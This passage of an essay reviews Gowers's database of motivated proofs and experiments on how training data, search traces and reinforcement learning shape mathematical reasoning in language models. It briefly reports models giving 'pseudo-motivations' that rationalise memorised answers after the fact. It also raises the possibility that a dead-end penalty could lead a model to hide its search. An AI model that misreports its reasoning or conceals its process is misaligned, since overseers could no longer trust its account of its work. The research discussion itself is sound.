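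The continuity example also makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The textbook proof factors x² − 9 and bounds x + 3 by 7, though only after announcing δ, and a reader can recover the motivated version by working backwards through the check. Textbooks contain so many proofs of this kind that a model could plausibly learn the moves from the finished versions. If motivated proofs have an advantage, it should be largest where checking a construction gives little hint of how to find it, as with the polynomial lemma behind the cap-set solution.

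Moves are also of limited use without the judgement to choose between them. The short menus reduce an unlimited choice of formulas to a few options, but the user still has to pick one, which takes the "nose" that Gowers suspected models lack. By his account, it is also needed for trying to prove the opposite of what one wants, and for making a guess that will probably fail in order to learn from how it fails. A database of successful proofs would show which move worked in each state, but it would be less useful for learning which tempting moves to avoid unless it also kept the attempts that users abandoned.

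### Can the moves reach a surprising idea?

A fixed set of moves may cover routine ingenuity but miss large conceptual leaps. Gowers treats this as an open challenge. He has considered prizes for proofs with steps that look especially hard to motivate, and gives the cap-set solution as an example.

His 2022 attempt to motivate the use of the Baire category theorem shows the difficulty. Under suitable conditions, this theorem guarantees that infinitely many sets have a point in common if each contains "almost all" points in a certain sense. Someone might need a single x that satisfies infinitely many conditions, and find it easy to satisfy each condition with a different x. An experienced mathematician would then ask whether almost every x satisfies each condition because, if so, there are standard tools, including the Baire theorem, for finding one that satisfies them all.

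That explanation would satisfy most students. To express it in his system, Gowers had to imagine adding the heuristic to the library as a formal statement about "small" sets. He then struggled to say, in terms the program could use, why the reformulated target was better than the original. He also saw the risk of cheating by adding a new principle whenever he couldn't explain a proof, though it did not worry him much. The risk is serious for the transfer argument, because if the library gains a principle for every surprising theorem, the system becomes a store of particular ideas again and will fail on a new problem that needs a new principle.

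Gowers also conceded that it may be unrealistic to motivate every move before making it. He would allow a small search if there are only a few branches and one of them soon leads to something clearly desirable. This exception makes the system more realistic, but it makes motivated steps harder to distinguish from lucky ones.

### Who decides what is obvious

The ChatGPT rule of thumb turns a vague word into something a program can check, but the result depends on which model is used. As models improve, more theorems will be among their first suggestions, so a step that counts as a rabbit out of a hat one year may count as obvious the next. Gowers expects the rule to fail when a model makes a highly non-obvious suggestion that happens to work, and plans to pay moderators to catch such entries.

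Contamination makes this worse. A model that has read the cap-set solution would probably suggest polynomials as soon as it recognised the problem, and the suggestion would seem obvious only because the model had already seen the answer. A judge with a knowledge cutoff before the original proof would be safer, but a model that old might be poor at the other moves.

Gowers wrote in 2022 that mathematicians broadly agree on what a proof is but have no such clear consensus on what makes a convincing explanation of where an idea came from. *As Thurston says* cites experiments that challenge the assumption that mathematicians agree on which proofs are elegant.

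Even the project's own documents seem to differ on which proofs count as motivated. Frieder and colleagues discuss the theorem that some set of n whole numbers has only 2n − 1 different pairwise sums. They class as unmotivated the proof that simply takes the numbers from 1 to n, and instead offer a long chain of inequalities that leads to evenly spaced numbers. Yet Gowers's later rules let a user try the simplest candidate, which here is arguably the numbers from 1 to n.

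### Stories written afterwards

Someone who already knows a proof can always invent a neat route to it. Gowers would accept an invented route, since he wants to know why the proof was possible to find, not what its author was thinking. The philosophers Hamami and Morris (2023) defend reconstruction on other grounds, arguing in *Understanding in Mathematics* that to understand a proof is to rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. For training, an invented account is good enough if its steps would have led someone who didn't already know the proof to find it. It does harm if the choice of steps secretly relied on knowing the proof.

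Frieder and colleagues showed two language models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2, a definition and worked examples, then asked them for motivated proofs of five elementary theorems. For two of the five, neither model produced a proof that the researchers considered sufficiently motivated.

One of those two was Cantor's theorem, which can be illustrated with a town where everyone writes a list of some of the town's residents. The theorem implies that at least one possible list is nobody's. The usual proof presents the list of all residents who do not appear on their own lists. A motivated proof starts without a specific list and works out how one could differ from the list of an arbitrary resident, say Anna. The new list has to disagree with Anna's about someone, and the only resident mentioned so far is Anna herself. It should therefore include her exactly when her own list does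 not.

The attempt by o1-preview used the phrase "an important question arises" to introduce the question of whether an element belongs to its own set, but gave no reason for asking it. Frieder and colleagues call this a pseudo-motivation. Llama's attempt stated both that x belongs to its set and that it does not, then gave the textbook construction anyway. The researchers considered this consistent with a model that had seen the result in training and was rationalising it afterwards.

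Both models date from 2024 and five theorems is a tiny sample, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. The kind of failure still matters for the transfer argument, because it shows that a model can imitate the style of a motivated proof as easily as the style of a paper. Training on chatty explanations might teach a model to disguise unmotivated steps better. The ban on typing offers some protection, since a model working through the interface could not name Cantor's set until its moves had produced it.

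Automatic judges may not recognize an unmotivated proof that looks motivated. When Frieder and colleagues showed the models unmotivated proofs that Llama had written while trying to motivate them, o1-preview rejected them in 13 of 15 trials, but Llama rejected them in only 3. Llama did better when it had to choose the motivated proof from a pair that included one of these. It chose correctly 19 times out of 24, where guessing would give about 12.

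### The size of the database

Even if the project meets its target of 1,000 entries, at 2,000 words each they would total 2 million words, while leading models train on trillions. Mixed into pretraining data, they would probably have little effect because conventional proofs would far outnumber them.

Gowers has in mind the more specialised use of training a system to play the game of generating structured motivated proofs. Each entry provides many training examples, because every move pairs a state with a choice. If an average proof took 30 moves, 1,000 proofs would supply 30,000 such pairs. A system that learned to play tolerably well could generate more proofs under the same rules, but people would have to check them for errors and disguised guesses. A collection of this size would also be large enough to test whether models can produce motivated proofs at all, as Frieder and colleagues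 recommend.

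## Experiments that change what a model reads

Gowers's database is not ready to train on, but other researchers have already changed models' training data and measured the effect. Some add reasoning that the original texts leave out, and others remove text from the data so that certain ideas never appear in it.

### Writing down the missing reasoning

*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) criticizes proofs on much the same grounds as Gowers does. To address the problem, it uses a language model to reconstruct the thoughts behind a text, then trains a model on the thoughts and the text together.

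Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested this idea on mathematics. They took TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages in five steps:

1. They split each page into passages of about eight sentences.
2. They showed each passage, along with the three before it, to GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. They asked it for the missing background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the passage.
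3. They put this "latent thought" between special markers. At random, it went either before the passage, so that TinyLlama practised thinking and then writing, or after it, so that TinyLlama practised working out the thought behind a text.
4. They trained TinyLlama to predict the combined text in the usual way.
5. In tests, they prompted TinyLlama to reason between the same markers before answering.

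For example, if a page says to colour the 10×10 board with four colours, the thought might explain why four colours help with 1×4 tiles. But GPT-4o-mini writes that explanation after reading about the four colours, so it may give reasoning that only someone who already knew the answer could have produced.

Ruan and colleagues compared several kinds of training text by training versions of TinyLlama on about 8 billion tokens (words and word fragments) each. All but one version started from the same 480 million tokens of web pages. The researchers tested each version on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems.

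| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Only part of the rise from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH came from the thoughts. Paraphrases that added no reasoning raised the score by 5.3 points. Including reasoning steps in the paraphrases added another 8.3, and writing separate thoughts for each passage added the last 6.0.

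Keeping each thought with the passage it explained did help. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages instead, the score fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. The markers also mattered, since the fully trained model scored only 20.3% on MATH when the example solutions in the prompt were outside them.

These thoughts also differ from motivated proofs because they can help a reader see why a claim is true without showing how anyone thought of it or what they tried first. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini emphasised step-by-step derivations, and a published example explains why a statistician centres data before analysing it.

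### More text, more computation or a better teacher

Adding thoughts gives a model more text to read, takes extra computation, and passes on knowledge from the model that writes the thoughts. Any of these could raise scores even if the reasoning itself does not help.

The amount of text is the easiest factor to control. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first trained on ordinary documents, and the second on documents followed by commentary from Qwen3-8B, which they had prompted to simulate an expert thinking through the text. The second model trained on about a third as many documents, but it scored 21.8% on MATH, compared with 9.1% for the first, and 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2%. The gap was wider after both models trained on the same 2 billion tokens of worked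 reasoning. The second model then scored 35.2% on the 2024 AIME, a harder school competition, and the first scored 1.0%.

The two models received the same amount of training, but writing the commentary took roughly 20,000 hours on a graphics processor. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) shows why this extra computation matters, using a different kind of artificial text as a warm-up before ordinary training. The warm-up helped when it was added to a small amount of natural text. When total computation was equal, though, natural text did at least as well in every setting.

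The influence of a better teacher is harder to rule out. Qwen3-8B was already far more capable than a model starting from scratch, and its commentary could pass on facts and methods that the documents lacked. It might even pass on solutions to test problems, since MATH dates from 2021. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a commentator with 1.5 billion parameters gave better results on most tests than one with 7 billion, so the teacher doesn't have to be large. But both commentators had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't rule out teaching by a stronger model.

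In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write different kinds of extra training text for a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of web pages. They estimated that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to predict new web pages as well as the model given paraphrases, and 1.80 times as much to match the one given inserted thoughts. Joining paraphrases of the same page into one long document raised the figure for paraphrases to 1.64, so half of the thoughts' advantage over separate paraphrases was available without any added reasoning.

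Kim and colleagues also found that a student model five times as large gained more from the added text, although one might expect a stronger student to benefit less from its teacher. They did not test mathematics.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports an even closer comparison, using a model with about 600 million parameters trained entirely on artificial questions, reasoning and answers based mostly on Wikipedia. The researchers trained it again without the reasoning, keeping the questions, answers and number of tokens the same. Accuracy fell from 42.2% to 41.8% on multiple-choice tests and from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended questions. These effects are much smaller than those in the mathematical experiments, perhaps because many of these questions depend on facts.

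A model can also write its own thoughts. Ruan and colleagues gave TinyLlama a short start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, and then had it write four candidate thoughts for each passage of further text. A program chose one of the four at random, with chances in proportion to the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

Z is the thought and X is the passage. The numerator is the probability that the model, after seeing only the earlier text, would write the thought and then the passage. The denominator is the probability that it would write the thought after seeing the passage.

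This weighting counts against thoughts that depend on having seen the passage. Suppose two thoughts each have a 2% probability once the model has seen the passage. Without seeing it, the model would write the first thought 1% of the time, and the passage would then follow 30% of the time. The first thought's weight is 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.02, or 0.15. Without seeing the passage, the model would write the second thought only 0.01% of the time, but the passage would then follow 90% of the time because the thought almost reveals it. The second thought's weight is 0.0045, so the program would choose the first about 97% of the time. Real probabilities are far smaller, but the comparison works the same way.

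TinyLlama's MATH scores improved over three rounds in which it wrote thoughts and was retrained on them. It also beat versions trained only on the original text, whether they had the same total training or the same number of passes through the text. Choosing from more candidate thoughts helped further. These results are the best evidence that the gains do not come only from a stronger teacher, although GPT-4o-mini still supplied the first thoughts. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge that rewards useful thoughts, which brings the method closer to reinforcement learning.

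### Learning from dead ends

None of these methods specifically calls for failed attempts, though Gowers considers them an important omission from papers. Researchers have tested the value of failed attempts in Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. A computer program can produce as many complete searches for a solution as researchers need, including failed attempts.

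*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is still unused, and combining it with 10 gives 13 or 7. The program goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 or 1. It goes back again, finds 2 + 3 = 5, and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. A conventional solution would contain only the last two sums.

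In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one model from scratch on records of whole searches and another on the best solutions alone. Training on the searches raised accuracy by 25%, even though only 57% of the 500,000 searches in the training set reached the target, according to a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

This supports the idea that models can learn from mistakes, but the comparison has the same problem as the studies of added thoughts. A full search is longer than a solution, so the model trains on more text per problem and does more computation when it writes out its own search.

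A search record may be useful for training even if it leaves out some dead ends. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), shortening the Countdown searches used to train a model did not worsen its performance, and the model seemed to carry out some steps without writing them down. The researchers also compared programs for producing the records. Those that kept fewer branches gave shorter records but missed the solution more often, and no strategy was best on both counts.

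Countdown is much easier to search than mathematics. The available moves are known in advance, and a failed attempt ends in a wrong number. Someone trying to prove a theorem may have to invent a new mathematical object, and may not know for weeks that an approach has failed. The result is therefore better evidence about choosing among known moves than about finding an unexpected one, like the use of polynomials in the cap-set proof.

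### The order of a proof

Even without such records, models learn something about presentation from published mathematics. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) took six common rules and four longer proofs from earlier research on how mathematicians read equations. They put the expressions in each example into every possible order and measured the probability that four language models assigned to each version.

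The models clearly preferred the natural order in nine of the ten cases. The exception was the product rule for derivatives written with f and g, but the models preferred its natural order too when the researchers wrote f(x) and g(x) instead. The preference usually remained when the researchers reworded the examples or replaced the variable names with emojis, so it did not come only from memorizing the exact text.

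All four models in this small study had already finished training, so the study does not show that a natural order helps a model learn. "Natural" here means the order in which mathematicians usually present an argument, which may differ from the order in which they found it. For example, a model that learned to state δ = min(1, ε/7) at the start of a continuity proof would be following a convention of presentation.

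### Taking ideas away

Removing text from a model's training data can show what the model does without a particular idea. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this for the number zero in *Nothing from Something*. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on English text without mathematical symbols and with almost no digits. They then taught it to add and subtract the numbers from 1 to 9. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 or 20.

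The model could not solve problems such as 2 + 6 + 0, and pretraining on ordinary text did not change this. But when 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, the model solved more than 60% of such problems in the test, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Pretraining on ordinary text roughly halved the number of examples it needed. If larger models behave similarly, a test of originality has to keep even a few examples of the idea out of the training data.

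Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. The model did better without middle digits such as 4 and 5 than without 0 or 9, perhaps because filling gaps between familiar numbers is easier than going beyond them. Two models with about a billion parameters also failed the zero test, but all these models are tiny by current standards, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering.

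Training a model only on old text keeps many later ideas out of its training data. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. The chessboard puzzle dates from 1946, so if such a model found the colouring proof, it could not have recalled the proof from a retelling. It might, however, have adapted an older colouring argument.

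That reasoning depends on keeping later text out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie correctly identified the US president in 1936. The researchers tried to prevent such leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of writing from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the text. When they trained the model to answer questions, they built the answers from old documents, using only words from the source and a short list of function words.

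A further test used historical events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern model showed no such drop. When asked what each event was and when it happened, the version of TypewriterLM with the most leakage of later information gave the right year and correct further details for about one in 1,168 events after 1913.

That low figure does not rule out leaks, because the same version passed this test for only 6.2% of events before 1914, which its training data was much more likely to cover. The test will miss most leaks in a model that recalls little of its training data. Talkie passed for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, so a low score on later events is better evidence of what its training data contained.

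Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals and other series. The catalogue may give the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1914. This is a particular risk in mathematics, where some journals have published new proofs for well over a century.

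The leakage tests and other scores that Luo and colleagues report don't show whether historical models can prove new theorems. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. The wording of questions is part of the problem. When the researchers rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while a modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A mathematics test would need similar care with terms and notation.

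A fair comparison also needs a second model of the same design, trained on the same amount of recent text. Even then, a failure by the model trained on older text would be hard to interpret. Removing everything written after 1913 takes away decades of other mathematics along with a later proof, so the model might fail because it lacks the background. A success would be more informative, provided the proof had not leaked into the training text. Neither result would show whether motivated proofs make better training data, since old books contain unmotivated proofs too.

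### A direct test of motivated proofs

None of these studies compares models trained on conventional proofs with models trained on motivated proofs of the same theorems. If anyone has published such an experiment, it is not well known.

Supplying the explanations at test time would take less computation than retraining, but it would not test the effect of training on them. Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, gave models a map of 364 theorems and definitions, with 9,434 links such as "generalises" or "analogous to". No model's overall success rate rose by more than 3 percentage points with the map, a search of Lean's mathematical library, or both, whereas training on Lean proofs raised success rates by 33 to 38 points. The map also shows how theorems are related, not how someone found a proof.

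A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on conventional proofs and the other on motivated proofs of the same theorems. Motivated proofs are longer, so the first copy should train on several differently worded conventional proofs of each theorem to match the second copy's token count. The same person or model should write all the proofs, so that neither copy learns from a better writer.

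Two more copies would help to separate motivation from detail and style:

- One would read conventional proofs that justify every step at length but never explain the main construction. A continuity proof of this kind would carefully show why x + 3 is less than 7, but would still begin with δ = min(1, ε/7).
- The other would read proofs that sound like an account of discovery without giving real reasons, such as o1-preview's attempt at Cantor's theorem.

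The test problems should come from areas that the training proofs do not cover. Models trained on proofs about continuity could try tiling problems, ranging from slight variations on known puzzles to problems that need a new method. Each copy should have the same number of attempts and the same limit on the length of its written reasoning, because a model trained on longer proofs may write more and gain from the extra computation. Lean could check the answers, or experts could mark them without knowing which copy wrote each one.

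If motivated proofs teach transferable moves, the copy trained on them should beat all the others, and its lead should grow as the problems become less familiar. If detailed conventional proofs work just as well, the benefit comes from explanation in general. An equal gain on familiar and unfamiliar problems would also support Gowers's claim only weakly.

The experiment would need many problems. With 500 problems and success rates near 20%, the scores of two equally good models would typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points through chance alone. Researchers should also train each copy several times, since results vary between runs.

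Finding enough motivated proofs may be the main obstacle. If Gowers's database reached its target size, it might hold about 3 million tokens, less than 1% of the number in the web pages that Ruan and colleagues used, before adding any thoughts. A test with so little text would probably have to start with a model that can already write proofs, and that model will have been trained on a great many conventional ones.

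## What reinforcement learning adds to the literature

A model can get the reasoning that authors leave out from rewritten proofs, or by practising through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the strongest reply to Gowers's argument about training data, because a model that runs into dead ends itself doesn't need papers to record them.

### The training loop

For a problem with a checkable answer, one round of training has four steps:

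1. The model writes several attempts, usually 8 or 16.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above it and each failure is 0.125 below it.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, making the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

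The next attempts come from the adjusted model. In GRPO, the most common version of this loop, a problem has no effect if all eight attempts fail, because they all get the same score and so none is above or below the average.

Suppose a model working on the 1×4 tile problem tries the usual chessboard colouring, which never works, in 90% of its attempts, and four colours, which always works, in the other 10%. A group of eight attempts then has a 57% chance of including a success. If each group with a success doubles the odds that the model uses four colours, its use of them rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% after four such groups. But if the model initially tries four colours only once in 10,000 attempts, about 1 group in 1,250 will include a success, and training may never begin to improve the model. The text the model learned from still matters, because it determines which ideas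 the model tries often enough to earn a reward.

### Backtracking without pruning

The same loop can train a model to abandon a failed approach. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 25% chance of working, and the model can detect when one has failed. It will succeed 25% of the time if it stops after one approach, and 58% of the time if it tries up to three. Attempts in which the model drops a failed approach and tries another therefore earn rewards more often, so training makes that behaviour more common.

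The reward does much less to train the model to choose a promising approach first. A correct answer scores 1 whether it comes after one dead end or twelve. Training also makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely, including the dead ends. Checking proofs with Lean would not change this, since a proof found after twelve dead ends is as valid as any other.

Developers limit the length of each attempt, and an attempt that runs out of space scores 0. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured the effect of such limits by comparing 20 publicly released models with their versions from before reward training. When the earlier version often ran out of space, most of the change in score came from finishing within the limit. In Yang's own training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, reward training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution. The model's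 accuracy did not change on problems that it finished both before and after training.

A tight limit can therefore reduce hesitation, but that is different from learning which direction to take. When the limit was generous, reward training tended to make solutions longer, which fits Gowers's suspicion that fast systems have little incentive to prune.

### New ability or better use of the old one

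Since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. The paper compared reward-trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before that training. The mathematical tests used several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six sets of problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the largest base model than for its trained version.

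Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 20%, and training changes these rates to 0.1% and 80%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the model has almost stopped solving the first problem. The 2026 paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds that reward training helps a model when its most common answer is right, and harms it when the right answer is present but rare.

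Lucky guesses could also explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the set of simpler word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, so guessing explains only a small part of the result.

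Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. They also found that a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. This contrast supports the view that training text matters more than practice, although the text came from another model rather than from mathematicians.

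Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that is its true success rate, it is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (the probability is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶). Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model, most of the damage came late. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

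They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the gain didn't show in the overall score. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts nearly half the time.

A further experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is harder to explain by chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their version of the loop gives each failure a score of −1 instead of comparing it with the average, so these updates could only make the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model improved by learning what not to do, information that published proofs leave out.

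The gains were small, though. On three tests, the method Chen and colleagues built on this idea either matched the base model's pass@256 or beat it by less than half a point. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems on a 30-problem test.

Yang's comparison also found little evidence of new ability. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the earlier model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the earlier model solved, the gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved, and just 3.5% (about five) held up after more attempts or a close reading. The models had already learned to write long reasoning before the reward training, often from a stronger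 model's solutions, so the reward training may have had less to add.

Practice still matters despite these results, even if it only sharpens existing skills. Suppose a proof needs five steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model will complete the proof about once in 13 attempts, which makes the proof feasible without the model learning any new step.

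### Varying pretraining and practice separately

Researchers who test released models rarely know what was in the pretraining data, and contamination has distorted some reward experiments on Qwen models, which many of these studies use. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided both problems by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems. The pretraining problems needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the models on problems of different lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

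On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems longer than any in pretraining. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably raise it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

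Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Practice did not help the model transfer its skills to the new setting when simple problems in that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, the model could learn to solve even problems with 20 operations there. Similarly, in the experiment on the number zero, a model needed some examples of an idea, but only a few.

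Practice in this experiment extended chains of familiar steps, which is useful in mathematics but does not require a new kind of step. Researchers can use chess to look for individual choices that a model almost never made before. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles, but only if every move was correct.

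On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened wrong ones. This helps explain why both sides of the dispute can find support. Pass@1 kept rising with training, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

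More pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Versions pretrained on more text, up to 200 billion tokens, improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, needed no human games. Language models still need to be trained on the literature first, because without pretraining they would almost never write a correct solution and so would almost never earn a reward.

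### Learning to find counterexamples

Imitation and practice can also have opposite effects on the same model. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems. They kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements, each with a short program that checks proposed counterexamples.

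One of the theorems is that if none of a, b and ab is the square of a rational number, then √a + √b is not a root of any nonzero polynomial of degree below 4 with rational coefficients. This is false without the condition on a, since a = 1 and b = 2 give 1 + √2, which is a root of x² − 2x − 1.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate 1,000 counterexamples. They then gave it reward training on 3,506 other false statements, with four attempts at each. On 201 new false statements, the model found a valid counterexample in a single attempt 30% of the time before training, 35% after imitation and 50% after reward training. With eight attempts, the figures were 49%, 64% and about 68%. Imitation produced most of the gain with eight attempts and reward training most of the gain with one, as one would expect if reward training mainly sharpens existing skills.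 Some of the gain from imitation came from learning the required format, though, since more than half of the model's responses before training lacked it.

Imitation had a serious side effect. Zouak and colleagues also showed the model 347 true theorems, for which the correct response was that no counterexample exists. After imitation, it never gave that response in the format used for training. When they asked directly whether each theorem was true, it called 70% of them false. On false statements, the share of responses proposing an object that met all the remaining conditions but did not break the conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. This looks like the behaviour Gowers described, in which a model produces a convincing construction that does not work.

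Reward training repaired much of the damage, even though it used no true theorems either. One version of the reward gave credit only for an object that broke the conclusion, so a wrong object and an answer that there was no counterexample both scored zero. The other gave partial credit for an object that met the remaining conditions and deducted 0.30 for answering that there was no counterexample, so a wrong object usually scored higher than that answer. Models trained with the two versions found counterexamples about equally often, but their results on true theorems differed greatly.

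To test for memorisation, the researchers separated true theorems whose altered versions had appeared in the reward training from those whose altered versions had not:

| Model | Altered version seen | Altered version unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7% | 24.4% |
| After imitation | 0% | 0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 43.3% | 27.4% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 70.7% | 61.4% |

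The untrained model also scored about 6 points higher on the first group, so those theorems were probably a little easier. Allowing for that, familiarity might explain about 3 points of the gap under the outcome-only reward and 10 points under partial credit. The outcome-only model's advantage on unseen theorems is far too large to come from memorizing the altered versions, though the theorems themselves may well have been in its pretraining data.

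The evidence that reinforcement learning repairs the damage from imitation is clearer than the evidence that it improves on the original model. Before training, the model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and such responses count as wrong in these scores. If the last "true" or "false" in an unfinished response counts as its answer, the untrained model scores 86% on the full set of true theorems and the outcome-only model scores 69%. After imitation, the model scores 0% under either rule.

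The imitation examples also contained only false statements, so nothing in them taught the model when to stop looking for a counterexample. Zouak and colleagues accept that adding true theorems would probably remove the problem. The experiment therefore shows that imitating a one-sided selection of successes can harm a model, but not that imitation always does. Published proofs resemble such a selection in some ways. The experiment also trained the model to propose complete objects and have a program test them, so it improved guess and check but did not replace it.

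### Penalties for dead ends and borrowed answers

Gowers hoped that penalizing dead ends and borrowed answers might lead a model to work more like a human and do better on the kinds of problems where models had so far made little impact.

A simple version would take 0.05 off the reward for each dead end. A solution after 2 dead ends would then score 0.90, and one after 12 would score 0.40, so training would favor better choices of direction. But the penalty could also train the model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and explores 10 dead ends whether or not it succeeds. Its average score is 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4, while giving up at once would score 0. Applying the penalty only to successful attempts avoids this, since the average score becomes 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

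Deciding what counts as a dead end is also hard. A penalty for dead ends would have to exempt the deliberate wrong guesses that Gowers values as a way to learn. A model might also avoid the penalty by writing down less of its search, as the Countdown models seemed able to do.

Length limits are the closest thing to this penalty in the experiments above, and Yang's results show that they can reduce hesitation without improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried a more direct approach, basing 80% of the reward on correct intermediate steps and 20% on the answer. Rewards that took account of the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems longer than those used for practice. This worked because the researchers had generated the problems and knew every step of the solutions. Nobody could list the steps for an open problem, and a list taken from a published proof would reward the model for following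 the author's route.

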